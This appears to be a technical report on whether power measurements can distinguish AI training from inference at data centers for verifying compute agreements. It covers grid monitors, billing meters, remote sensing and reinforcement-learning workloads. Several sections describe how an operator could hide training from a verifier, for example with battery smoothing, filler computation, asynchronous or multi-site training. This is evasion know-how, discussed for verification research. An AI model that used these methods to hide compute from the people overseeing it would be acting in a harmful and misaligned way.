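The training half of the simulation has some support from published measurements, but the researchers did not check the inference half against real traces. The simulated inference load is probably too noisy for a large site. The standard deviation of its power is about 40 percent of the job's peak, and most of that variation occurs within seconds. In the production inference cluster that Patel and colleagues measured, the largest change within two seconds was 9 percent of provisioned power. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also predicts smaller swings from inference, because fewer servers may be synchronized.

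Kimpson and colleagues chose a noisy model of inference to make the test harder. But less noisy inference could cause false alarms, because the tracker's score depends on how much a signal stands out from the background, not on its size in megawatts. Suppose the site ran 10,000 independent copies of the simulated inference service. The random variation would fall by a factor of 100, from 36 percent of the site's peak power to 0.36 percent. If a permitted fine-tuning job used 1.25 percent of the site's power and its draw dropped by 80 percent in each cycle, it would cause a swing of 1 percent. Its line would stand out from the background, and the tracker might flag a site that was keeping to its declaration.

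The large run in the simulation swings by about 27 percent of the site's peak power, so a verifier could tell it from a small job by the absolute size of the swing if the operator had not smoothed the load. With a smoothed load, the verifier would have to estimate the run's size from its energy use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use only weakly limits the possible amount of hidden computation. They accept that the tracker would find permitted runs as well as prohibited ones.

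Because the false-alarm rate is uncertain, they propose setting the threshold from the site's own records, made when no training was running. These would replace the simulated inference with real inference. But any training in those records could raise the threshold and let later training go undetected, so someone would have to confirm that there was none.

Existing datasets could test part of the inference model. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power during inference ten times a second, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) has detailed GPU power traces from inference and fine-tuning. These could show whether inference on one server has a hidden rhythm, but not how much of it remains when thousands of servers run together. They also would not test the background load, which consists of the same eight small jobs in every simulation. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026)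 points out that a model with a fixed number of jobs leaves out the variation that comes from scheduling.

### Storage in front of the meter

A large and fast enough battery or capacitor bank between the chips and the meter would make the metered load flat, and no analysis could recover the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this setup. They note that it would not slow training, but the operator would have to buy equipment that can handle the full swing in power, replace it as it wears out, and pay for the energy lost in every cycle.

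One proposal is to move the meter, or add another, between the energy storage and the chips. A meter on the storage would also work, because equipment that cancels the step cycle has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. Either solution is simple if the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the storage is inside each rack, the verifier needs meters much closer to the chips, which makes the method much less convenient.

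A flat load would not by itself be a sign of cheating. Southern Company, a US utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. A 100-megawatt training run whose power dropped by 30 percent in each step could exceed that limit without smoothing.

However, smoothing may have to remove almost all of a run's power swing to hide it from the tracker. According to its designers' equations, the Stanford rack battery would reduce a 3-megawatt swing in a 10-megawatt run to less than 0.1 megawatts, or 1 percent of the run's power. On the simulation's scale, 1 percent is 8.5 watts, about twice the noise in a single meter reading. Each 16-second frame combines 320 readings, so the tracker might still find a swing near that size if nothing else at the site varied at similar frequencies.

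Filler computation is harder to counter because it removes the power swing inside the chip, so moving the meter wouldn't help. In the simulations, the tracker detected every run in which the operator partly filled in the low-power phases. Meta's engineers reported that the pulses disappeared when they used filler on a real cluster, but they didn't use a tracker to look for them.

### Training without a cycle in the search band

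The method only targets synchronous training. If groups of chips worked without waiting for each other, their cycles would no longer line up, and the site's power would look more like that of inference. Kimpson and colleagues treat such asynchronous training as outside the scope of their results, but they did try their three classifiers on one simulated run. Two detected 47 and 59 percent of the records, and the third detected all of them.

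A synchronous run can also be too slow for the search band. Judging by the speeds that Scher and Thiergart cite, each training step of the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 Hz, while the search starts at 0.3 Hz. The tracker might still find such a run, because an abrupt rise and fall in power also produces weaker lines at two, three and more times its basic frequency. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. They add that an operator who deliberately slowed the steps would need larger batches, which eventually make training less efficient.

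### What measurements from real sites show

Few outsiders have the data to test this. Cheerla finds that almost all studies of workload-driven power oscillations use artificial load profiles or profiles derived from telemetry. At a March 2026 event of NASPI (2026), a forum for people who work with grid monitors, one attendee said that very few public profiles come from actual facilities rather than test rigs. Kimpson and colleagues plan an experiment with many GPUs and an external meter, but lacked the equipment when they wrote. A single A100 was a poor substitute because it had no other chips to wait for, and the step cycle changed its power by only about 0.4 percent.

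The closest public evidence is about a year of grid-monitor data from a 100-megawatt data center in the territory of Dominion Energy, a Virginia-based utility. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) starts with power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts, repeating at 0.4 Hz, that operators noticed after a line outage in July 2025. The swings at first looked like a sign of grid instability, but the longer record showed that they came from the data center's own load and had started before the outage.

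The site had several such patterns, each lasting at least several days. A 0.7 Hz cycle dominated from June to early September 2024 and never returned. The 0.4 Hz cycle appeared almost a year after the site started up. The most common cycle, 0.2 Hz, is below the tracker's search band, but its multiples at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz are within it. The 0.2 Hz lines moved continuously in December 2024 but stayed in place in 2025.

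These records support two of the simulation's assumptions, that a strong cycle can pass through a real facility's power equipment to the grid and that its frequency can wander. But Mishra and colleagues did not establish what the data center was running. If training caused the cycles, the tracker could have detected it for weeks at a time. Otherwise, all of those alarms would have been false.

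## What can a utility or a distant observer see?

A utility's billing data show how a site's load changes over days and weeks, but not the step cycle of training. A fast grid monitor at the site's connection can record that cycle unless the operator has smoothed it out. An observer without the utility's help can often tell that a site is running, but will find it much harder to learn what it is running.

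### Billing meters

A billing meter typically totals energy over 15 minutes or an hour. A 15-minute average keeps at most 0.04 percent of a 1 Hz swing, by the formula in the previous section. The example run's 3-megawatt swing would shrink to about 1 kilowatt, which is far too small to detect in a load of nearly 9 megawatts.

Longer pauses are easier to see in averaged power data. A 30-second checkpoint lowers the example run's 15-minute average by about 2 percent, but a failure that idles the whole run for two hours would leave an obvious gap even in hourly data. Several such gaps, each followed by a return to the same power level, would be consistent with a synchronous training run that keeps failing and restarting.

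But a site's grid load can also drop sharply while its chips keep working. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line led many data centers in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the drop at roughly 3,000 megawatts, while Mughees and colleagues estimate a net reduction of about 3,900. They also cite 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 in which large computing loads fell by more than 100 megawatts during grid disturbances. An analyst would have to check a drop against a record of grid faults before attributing it to a failed training job.

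Utility control rooms have somewhat faster data. Their supervisory systems usually update every one to five seconds, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US national laboratory PNNL. If each update were an instantaneous reading, some would show the example run at 10 megawatts and others at 7. The utility would know that the load was unsteady, but could not work out how often it rose and fell.

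### Grid monitors

The standard fast instrument on a transmission grid is the phasor measurement unit (PMU), or synchrophasor. It samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, estimates the size and timing of the 60 Hz wave over a short window, and reports the result 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Each report has a precise time stamp, so analysts can line up records from distant substations.

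Most training cycles fall in the frequency range where PMUs work best. Chatterjee and colleagues consider PMUs well proven between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, because utilities have long used them to watch generators swing against each other at those frequencies. A PMU with a window of a tenth of a second captures 98 percent of the amplitude of a 1 Hz swing. Even the slowest of these reporting rates is 15 times the rate Kimpson and colleagues need for their tracker.

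Faster oscillations are harder to measure. In October 2024 a PMU at a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas recorded a swing of 25 megawatts at about 7.5 Hz. A faster recorder there showed that the real swing was 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz. The PMU reported 30 times a second, so aliasing made the oscillation appear at roughly 30 − 23 = 7 Hz, and the averaging window halved its measured size. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that utilities need to record the raw voltage and current waveforms to check limits on fast oscillations.

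Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026) reply in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* that a weakened oscillation is not necessarily harder to detect. The window reduces the background noise at a given frequency by the same factor as the oscillation, so the oscillation stands out as much as before. In their simulations, a detector that examined one frequency at a time found an 8 Hz oscillation almost every time. A detector that added up the signal from 1 to 15 Hz found it less than 20 percent of the time, because the window had removed less of the noise at lower frequencies. The single-frequency detector failed only at 10 Hz, which a tenth-second window removes completely.

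The two groups disagree less than it seems, because a PMU can detect a fast oscillation but measure its size, or even its frequency, incorrectly. These errors matter for telling training from inference mainly when the oscillation is much faster than the usual step cycle.

Waveform recorders avoid both problems, but they produce so much data that most save it only when a disturbance triggers them. A training run that cycled steadily for weeks might never trigger a recording.

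### What the monitors have recorded

Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce a load trace from a working AI data center, first published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The trace contains both slow and fast repeating changes. They add that American Electric Power, a US utility, has reported similar traces from AI training. These examples support the idea that training cycles can reach the grid, but the people who chose them already knew the sites did AI work, so the examples don't show how often an analyst would be right about an unknown site.

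The 14.7 Hz oscillation in Virginia is a better guide to that problem. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) started from reports of flickering at three substations and compared the oscillation's strength along the lines between them. This pointed to a cluster of data centers, although one of the cluster's three substations had no monitor. The researchers could not see the equipment inside the data centers, so they needed the owner to confirm that the input stage of the backup power units was the cause.

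Their records also contain a rhythm much closer to that of training. The voltage dipped sharply once a second, and the dips became much larger for about ten seconds in every minute. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a data center's duty cycle might explain the larger dips, but don't establish this. Timing this exact looks more like a clock than a training run, whose steps vary in length. The voltage would still show a peak near 1 Hz, which an analyst could mistake for a sign of training.

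Where several sites share a substation, the utility may not know which one to ask. Mughees and colleagues write that operators generally cannot tell from the waveform at the connection point which of several co-located facilities is the dominant source. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) proposes finding the source from PMU data alone, but this needs a PMU where each facility joins the grid, and monitors on the main transmission lines would not be enough.

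### New rules for large loads

Grid companies are starting to install better instruments at data centers, for reasons unrelated to AI agreements. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that develop within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven recommended actions.

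NERC's alert recommends, among other actions, that grid companies install fault recorders at data centers or get access to existing ones. The recorders should run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when triggered. NERC lets the sampling rates vary by facility, so a recorder that complies with the alert might not capture a training cycle. Grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

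NERC also wants planners to ask what each site is for, such as AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or traditional computing, and to ask for percentages if the site is mixed. A significant change in use should be a reason to study the site's effect on the grid again. A utility that follows this advice won't have to infer the workload from the meter, though it could use the meter to check the operator's answer.

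Some grid operators and utilities have gone further and proposed limits on how much a site's power may swing. The table lists four that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, with the largest training run each would allow if power dropped by 30 percent in every training step, with no smoothing.

| Grid company or operator | Proposed limit | Largest unsmoothed run |
|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company | 25 MW for repeated changes within 5 seconds, and for oscillations above 0.1 Hz | About 83 MW |
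| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | 10 MW for repeated changes within 5 seconds | About 33 MW |
| Alberta's grid operator | 16 kW of change per tenth of a second, and ±160 kW for fast oscillations | About 0.05 MW, if the drop takes less than a tenth of a second |
| Long Island Power Authority | From 1 to 5 Hz, 10 MW in any two neighboring frequency bins and 20 MW in total; stricter from 5 to 55 Hz | Depends on the cadence |

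Alberta's limit is so strict that about 40 H100s training in step could exceed it. To enforce any of these limits, a utility needs instruments fast enough to record most training cycles. But operators will also have to smooth their largest runs to comply, so the rules could give utilities much better measurements of data centers while making these cycles, the clearest sign of training, harder to find.

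### Testing for a daily cycle

With only hourly data, the main clue is whether the load rises and falls with people's daily activity. A simple test would be to average the weekdays from several weeks of readings into one typical day, then divide that day's highest hourly load by its lowest.

The chips in one long training run should give a ratio close to 1. Changes in cooling and other overhead would raise it. At a site with a PUE between 1.1 and 1.2, the ratio would be 1.1 to 1.2 if the overhead varied from half to one and a half times its average during the day. In the NLR model of an inference site, a drop from 90 to 30 percent of servers in use gives a ratio of about 2.3. DeepSeek's server counts suggest a ratio of 1.6, based on a peak of 278 servers and a low of about 175 if the counts rose and fell evenly around their average.

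A ratio above about 1.5 would therefore suggest work that rises and falls with user demand, while one below 1.2 could come from cooling alone. These cutoffs are rough because they come from a simulation and one company's server counts rather than from meter readings at known sites.

The calendar can help distinguish changes in power use caused by users from those caused by weather. Outdoor temperature does not depend on the day of the week, so a regular weekend drop in power use would mean that cooling isn't the whole explanation. Public holidays provide the same check, and may indicate which country the users live in. Daylight saving time can also help, because changing the clocks shifts people's routines by an hour relative to the sun but doesn't shift the weather. But a consumer chatbot may be just as busy at weekends, so the lack of a weekend drop would not rule out inference.

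The most specific evidence would be a site's response to a known event, such as a two-hour outage of a popular AI service. According to the NLR figures, if requests stopped completely at a site with 60 percent of its servers in use, its computing equipment would draw about three-quarters less power. The drop would be plain in hourly data, and its timing would connect the site to a particular product. One match could be a coincidence, but several would be hard to explain otherwise. An outage could instead raise the load at some sites if the operator redirected requests to them. A product launch is less useful, because new servers starting up that week could also raise the load.

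### Other causes of a cycle

Ordinary cloud computing is the hardest alternative to rule out. The peak-to-average ratios that Li and colleagues give for conventional data centers, without citing a source, fall almost entirely within the range of the simulated NLR inference sites. Web services and office software are also used less at night and on weekends. A strong daily cycle suggests that a site serves people, but an analyst would need other evidence, such as purchases of AI chips, to conclude that it serves them with AI. A site that runs thousands of small training jobs can also have a daily cycle, as the NLR simulations showed.

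Demand response, in which a customer cuts its load when the grid is short of power, can make the power use of even a single training run rise and fall in a cycle. Mughees and colleagues list a trial in Phoenix in which a cluster of 256 GPUs reduced its power by 25 percent for three hours during peak electricity demand. In London, a cluster of 96 GPUs responded to more than 200 simulated grid events in five days, with power cuts of over a third in less than a minute. Google has contracts with five US utilities that cover 1 gigawatt of such reductions.

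If a training site made the Phoenix cut every weekday afternoon, its peak-to-trough ratio would be 1.33 and its load would follow a different pattern at weekends. The direction of the change would help to identify the cause, because demand response lowers the load when the grid is busiest, often when people are awake and using AI services. An inference site's load should usually be high at those times, unless it also takes part in demand response.

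On-site generation changes what the meter records without changing the computing. Solar panels would reduce the site's grid load around midday and could make a steady training run look like it follows a daily cycle. Gas turbines could make a varying inference load look steady. If an inference site's demand varied between 70 and 100 megawatts and its turbines supplied everything above 70, the utility's meter would record a constant 70 megawatts. NERC tells planners to collect information about on-site generation, so a utility may be able to correct for it, but an outsider with only the meter readings could not.

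### Why a flat load does not prove training

The turbine example is one of several ways an inference site can have a flat load. Routing requests between regions, training on idle servers at night and a lack of spare capacity at peak hours can also flatten it. Cryptocurrency mines, too, can draw constant power around the clock.

A flat load can still be useful evidence if it is much more common at training sites. Suppose 90 percent of training sites and 30 percent of inference sites have flat loads. For an analyst who started with even odds, finding a flat load would raise the probability of training to 75 percent. If 60 percent of inference sites had flat loads, the probability would rise only to 60 percent. These percentages are invented. Estimating the real ones would require meter data from many sites whose work was already known, and they would change if operators knew the test was in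 use.

### Observing a site without the utility

Heat and electric current are signs that a site is running, whatever its chips are doing. To learn more, an outside observer needs many readings at useful times, and most remote methods do not provide them.

Landsat 8 and 9, two US government satellites, record surface heat at a resolution of about 100 meters. Together they pass over most places every eight days, at about the same time of the morning, so their regular daytime images can't show how heat changes over a day. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, has a resolution of about 70 meters and passes over every few days, at different times of day. In principle, many months of its images could be combined to show how heat changes over an average day.

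The signal might be too weak even then. Suppose a 100-megawatt site covers 20 hectares, or about 20 Landsat pixels. Almost all of its electricity becomes heat, averaging 500 watts per square meter, about half the strength of midday sunlight. If the load fell to 70 megawatts, the heat would fall by 150 watts per square meter. Sun, wind and clouds can cause changes that large, and cooling systems that evaporate water carry away much of the heat without warming the roof. Thermal images are therefore better for showing that a large site has started up than for measuring its daily cycle. Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust supplements to their six layers of verification.

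**Sensors near power lines.** The current in a power line produces a magnetic field that a sensor can measure from outside the site's fence. A 100-megawatt site on a single 230-kilovolt line draws about 250 amps. With the three conductors 6 meters apart, the field 50 meters away would be about 0.2 microtesla. If the site's power dropped by 30 percent in each training step, the field would change by about 0.06 microtesla, which a good magnetometer taking hundreds of readings a second could easily detect.

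By this estimate, such a sensor could record both the step cycle and the daily cycle, much as a grid monitor would. The estimate is calculated rather than measured in the field, and it assumes that the line serves only one site. Many large sites have several lines, and an observer who measured only one could mistake a switch between lines for a change in load. Underground cables would make the measurement harder because their conductors lie close together and their fields mostly cancel.

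**Frequency and voltage elsewhere on the grid.** Grid frequency rises slightly when demand falls and drops when demand rises, so in principle a socket far from the site carries some information about it. Mughees and colleagues give the standard formula for how quickly frequency responds to a sudden imbalance. For a load that swings smoothly, it implies a frequency change of

Δ*f* = Δ*P* × *f*<sub>0</sub> / (4π × *f* × *H* × *S*)

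in each direction. Here Δ*P* is half the full power swing, *f*<sub>0</sub> is the grid's normal frequency, *f* is the cadence, *S* is the generating capacity, and *H* measures how much energy the spinning generators store.

A 100-megawatt run that drops by 30 percent has a Δ*P* of 15 megawatts. On a grid with 30 gigawatts of generators and an *H* of 4 seconds, both values from the simulations by Mughees and colleagues, power swings at 1 Hz would move the grid's frequency by only 0.0006 Hz. On a grid 20 times as large, the change would be 0.00003 Hz. In contrast, the loss of load in Virginia in July 2026 pushed the frequency of the eastern grid up to about 60.09 Hz. An observer could infer from that spike that a huge load had disconnected, but not what the computers had been doing.

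The effect could be larger if the cadence matched one of the grid's natural frequencies. Ko and Zhu simulated a grid with natural oscillations near 1.2 Hz, and the data centers' 1 Hz cycle appeared clearly in the grid's frequency. The coherence between the two signals, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, was above 0.6. In their most extreme case, with a very large share of AI load, the grid's frequency swung by about half a hertz.

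Even a clear frequency signal would not identify the site, because frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid. Voltage varies more by location. The 14.7 Hz oscillation in Virginia was strongest near the data centers that caused it, so several voltage sensors might narrow down the area. But Mishra and colleagues also mention a voltage dip that occurred once a minute and was visible throughout the network, so a voltage change measured in one place may have a distant cause.

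### Comparing several sites

An observer with data from many sites can test explanations that one site's data can't settle. Suppose an operator has one site in Virginia and another in Oregon, where clocks are three hours behind. If each site serves nearby users, daily power use should peak about three hours later in Oregon. If the operator pools requests and divides them between the sites, power use at both should rise and fall together. Afternoon heat also arrives about three hours later in Oregon, so the observer would first have to remove the effect of temperature.

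Routing requests between sites can flatten the load at each one, but the total load across all of an operator's inference sites should still follow the total number of requests. That number will vary unless the operator's users are spread evenly around the world. To use this variation, an observer would need to know every site the operator uses, including rented ones, and how much training runs at each.

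A training run spread over several sites could be easier to recognize than one at a single site. If all the chips finish each step together, every site should have the same cadence, and any slowdown at one should appear at the others. Two unrelated runs with the same average cadence would drift out of alignment. If step lengths vary by 10 percent, as in the model by Ko and Zhu, two runs that start together at 1 Hz would typically be half a step apart after about 12 seconds and a full step apart within a minute. PMUs share a common clock, so an analyst could check whether the steps at two distant sites stayed aligned for hours.

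Two sites on the same grid might also share a rhythm in their power use because both respond to the same disturbance. The eastern, western and Texas grids run independently, so a rhythm that matched in Virginia and Texas would be much harder to explain by a shared disturbance.

Developers can avoid this sign by having the sites exchange data less often. If the sites synchronized only every 500 steps, each site's power draw would follow its own 1 Hz cycle, and any shared pause would come about every eight minutes. A 15-minute meter would miss these pauses, though a utility's control-room data might show them if they lasted more than a few seconds. A failure that stopped the whole run could still leave matching gaps in the hourly records of sites hundreds of miles apart, but so could a software fault in a large inference service.

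These comparisons are predictions based on how training and inference work, and they can be made only if someone can collect the data. Different utilities hold the records for different sites. NERC tells grid companies to supply fault-recorder data to regional bodies and NERC on request, but only for investigating grid disturbances.

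## Which workloads blur the distinction?

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction most, because a training run can use most of its energy generating text, which is inference. Bulk inference can run day and night with no users waiting, and some training has no regular step cycle. A test with only two labels will probably misclassify some of this work.

### Reinforcement learning, phase by phase

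Pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and trains the model on its own answers. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer.

In each round of RL, the model first answers a batch of prompts, often several times each. Software then scores these answers, called rollouts, for instance by checking a math result. Finally, the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

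*Jet-RL* (2026) divides a round into decode, which writes the rollouts, prefill, which scores them with other models, and a training step, which performs the update with a forward and a backward pass. Scoring often takes so little time that *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats it as negligible.

Several groups have measured how much of RL is generation. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports how RL time was split for two models, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed the first 60 steps of some smaller runs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured energy instead, for the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models.

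| Source | What it measured | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Math model | 91% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Code model | 84% of time |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Basic workload | 49% of time |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | The same with long chains of thought | 58% of time |
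| Morrison and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model | 88% of RL energy |
| Morrison and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B Instruct, which gives shorter answers | 82% of RL energy |

Reinforcement learning (RL) was a small part of the final Olmo runs. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it used about 7 percent as much energy as pretraining. Morrison and colleagues expect RL's share to grow as models write longer answers and use more tools.

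Olmo's developers ran generation and training on separate H100s. The generating chips drew an estimated 600 watts each, nearly as much as the 620 to 649 watts drawn in pretraining. The chips that updated the weights averaged only 130 to 220 watts, because they were waiting for rollouts about three-quarters of the time. A test that treated high power as a sign of training would mislabel both groups.

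### When the phases take turns

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes several ways to arrange reinforcement learning. In the simplest, the same chips generate a batch of answers, train on it and start again.

The longest answers determine how long a round lasts. Olmo's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer, with a maximum of 32,768. At the 20 to 22 tokens a second that DeepSeek reports for its public service, an average answer would take about 8 minutes and the longest about 26. Chips that finish early sit idle until the last answer is done. *RollPacker* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this idle time.

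Power should therefore start high in each round and fall as fewer answers remain. Vercellino and colleagues measured a similar pattern when they gave one server a fixed batch of prompts. The server's power rose quickly, then either stayed level or declined until the batch was finished.

The update that follows generation may not produce the step cycle of pretraining. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, each round generated 512 answers (8 for each of 64 prompts), exactly one training batch, which implies a single weight update per round. If a round takes half an hour, it repeats at about 0.0006 Hz, far below the 0.3 Hz at which the facility tracker starts searching. Most five-minute records would then contain only generation.

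Slower meters might work better here, because one-minute averages could record a long plateau, a decline and a short burst, repeated for days. This pattern is a prediction. Any large job that processes prompts in fixed batches could also produce much of it without training anything.

### When the phases run at once

An operator who runs generation and training on separate groups of chips can still make the groups take turns. In asynchronous RL, both groups work at once, one generating new answers while the other trains the model on earlier ones. Developers have already used this method to train a released model, Olmo 3.

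The Olmo figures allow a rough estimate of the combined load. The 32B reasoning run used 2.5 times as many GPU-hours for generation as for training, so suppose it had 250 GPUs generating and 100 training. The training GPUs averaged about 212 watts. An idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, according to Vercellino and colleagues, so a training GPU that waited three-quarters of the time must have drawn about 630 watts when it worked.

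The generators would then draw a steady 150 kilowatts, while the trainers alternated between 7 and 63. The total would move between 157 and 213 kilowatts, a drop of 26 percent from the peak. This swing is nearly as deep as the one in Ko and Zhu's model of pretraining, but probably much slower. It would be shallower if waiting trainers draw more power than idle chips.

A chip-level sensor would indicate training in some parts of the building and only inference in others. In this example, five of every seven chips run only inference, so a verifier who checked a few at random could easily miss the ones that train.

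The generators may have their own regular power pattern, though. They need new weights after each update, or they fall too far behind the model in training. In one method that Sharma and colleagues tested, the generators pause in the middle of their answers, load the weights, recompute the KV cache for the text so far and continue. Recomputing the cache is prefill, which draws high power. If all the generators did this together, the site's power would briefly dip and then jump at every update. A chatbot service doesn't need to reload its weights every few minutes, so this pattern could be a useful sign of RL. These studies did not test it, however, and an operator could make the pattern harder to detect by updating the generators one group at a time.

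Energy-saving software could also change the power pattern. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that sets separate clock speeds for generation and training and slows down chips that are waiting. In their tests, it cut GPU energy per training token by 4 to 17 percent. Slowing the waiting chips would deepen the dips in power, and slowing the chips that are busy training would lower the peaks.

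### Inference without anyone waiting

Developers also run inference in bulk to test models or to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for training another. Olmo 3's developers spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on synthetic data at the Frontier supercomputer. The carbon estimate in Morrison and colleagues implies that this work used about 2 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than all of Olmo 3's final training runs combined. A sensor at Frontier that classified the work as inference would have been correct, although the work was done entirely for training.

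Evaluation can also happen during a training job. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts and swung widely while training was paused to generate test images. A classifier given only the data from those minutes would have had little evidence of training.

Bulk jobs can keep servers busy because all the prompts are available from the start. In offline tests by Vercellino and colleagues, one server's power leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts once the batch reached roughly 325 prompts, about the same as under heavy live traffic. A long queue of such batches would look almost flat in hourly data.

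On a fast meter, bulk inference might resemble training for another reason. Kimpson and colleagues point out that it repeats the same forward passes and data transfers in step, which could create a training-like cycle in power use. They suggest that servers dedicated to prefill could do the same under sustained load. A facility meter would show the cycle only if enough servers ran in step, since the power swings from unrelated batches would largely cancel out.

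Some AI companies charge less for batch requests, which can wait several hours. An operator can use these requests to fill quiet periods, much as DeepSeek does with research and training at night. Suppose live demand at a site needs 100 servers at the busiest hour and 40 at the quietest. Based on the NLR figures for busy and idle servers, the ratio of peak to minimum power would be about 2.0. If batch requests filled half of the spare servers at the quietest hour, the ratio would fall to 1.3. If they filled 80 percent, it would fall to 1.1, and the site could look like a training site in hourly data.

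### Agents that work overnight

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Each step is ordinary prefill and decode, so the power use of a large agent service should look like that of any other inference from second to second. Over a full day it may look different, because a person can start an agent in the afternoon and leave it running all night.

How much this flattens the daily cycle depends on how long the tasks last. Suppose the number of new tasks rises and falls smoothly over the day, and each task uses a constant amount of computing for *D* hours. The load at any moment then depends on how many tasks started in the previous *D* hours. This is a moving average, so the formula for a meter's averaging window also gives the share of the daily swing that remains. Almost the whole swing remains with one-hour tasks, 83 percent with eight-hour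 tasks, 64 percent with 12-hour tasks, and none with tasks that last a full day. The peak also moves later by half the length of a task. If starts of 12-hour tasks peak around 2 p.m., the load peaks around 8 p.m.

Agents that work for an hour or two would not hide a daily cycle in power use if people start them. Agents that start on a schedule, or that other software starts, might have no daily cycle. Testing these predictions would require traffic records that separate agents' requests from people's. Vercellino and colleagues divide the requests at their simulated inference site into conversation (62 percent) and coding (38 percent), with no category for agents.

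Agents also make RL less regular. During training they may have to wait for a tool or a simulated environment, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes, so rollouts in the same batch can take very different amounts of time.

### Training without the usual rhythm

**Fine-tuning.** Power use in many fine-tuning jobs follows a clear cycle, but the cycle may be too slow for the facility tracker. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2 to 16 servers. The variation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers' power use rises and falls together. The reported run times and evaluation counts imply roughly 4 to 10 seconds per step, or 0.1 to 0.25 Hz, which is below the 0.3 to 0.7 Hz that Ko and Zhu's model assumes. The job moved data between the GPUs and the servers' main memory in every step, which probably slowed it down.

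Average power is no more reliable for identifying fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues report 560 to 660 watts per GPU when the model was trained on example answers, but only 272 to 361 watts when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The lower range overlaps with typical power use during decode.

Asynchronous training makes the swings in total power use smaller. A 100-megawatt synchronous run might swing by 30 megawatts, but if it were split into 100 groups that don't wait for each other, the total would typically swing by about 3 megawatts. A probe on one chip could still detect the training.

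The run that Kimpson and colleagues call asynchronous had a single cycle whose timing wandered and slipped, so their classifiers' detection rates on it provide little evidence about runs with many groups out of step. The use of asynchronous RL is also weak evidence that developers pretrain asynchronously, because in RL the generators and trainers already do separate jobs. Meta's largest Llama 3 pretraining run was synchronous.

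**Training across several sites** could still show up on a local meter through each site's own step cycle, even if the sites exchange data only every few hundred steps. But the meter can't measure the size of the whole run. Under the assumptions in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, 100 clusters of 16 H100s could together reach the draft's threshold for a prohibited run, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in about a week if spreading out the work caused no loss of efficiency. None of those clusters would be large enough to need monitoring on its own. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart described training across sites as something developers were still improving.

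### What should count as training?

A rule could define training as any work that updates a model's weights. This definition suits power sensors best, since a probe can detect the update and a facility meter can detect regular steps. But it would cover a small company adapting a chatbot and leave out most of the chips in the Olmo example. An operator could put the chips that generate outputs at one site and the chips that update the weights at another, then truthfully declare the first site inference-only.

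The rollouts may also be valuable in themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) investigates whether the text from an RL run contains what the model learned. If it does, the generating site could pass on much of the benefit of training without changing any weights. The wording of the rule also matters for fine-tuning, because LoRA, a common method that Vercellino and colleagues used, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.

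Total computation fits the proposed agreements better, because they already set limits in operations. The rule would have to specify whether rollouts count. Power readings would also be a poor guide to the total. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and a training step takes about six. The trainers for the 32B Olmo reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. If the generators produced only those tokens, they added 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Generation would then account for a quarter of the operations but 88 percent of the energy.

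The total of about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP is half the level at which the draft agreement would require approval. But a verifier who converted the run's 95,900 GPU-hours at the efficiency the draft assumes would get about 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly 70 times that total. The true error is probably smaller, because the generators may have written answers that the trainers never used, but it would still be large enough to make a permitted run look like a violation.

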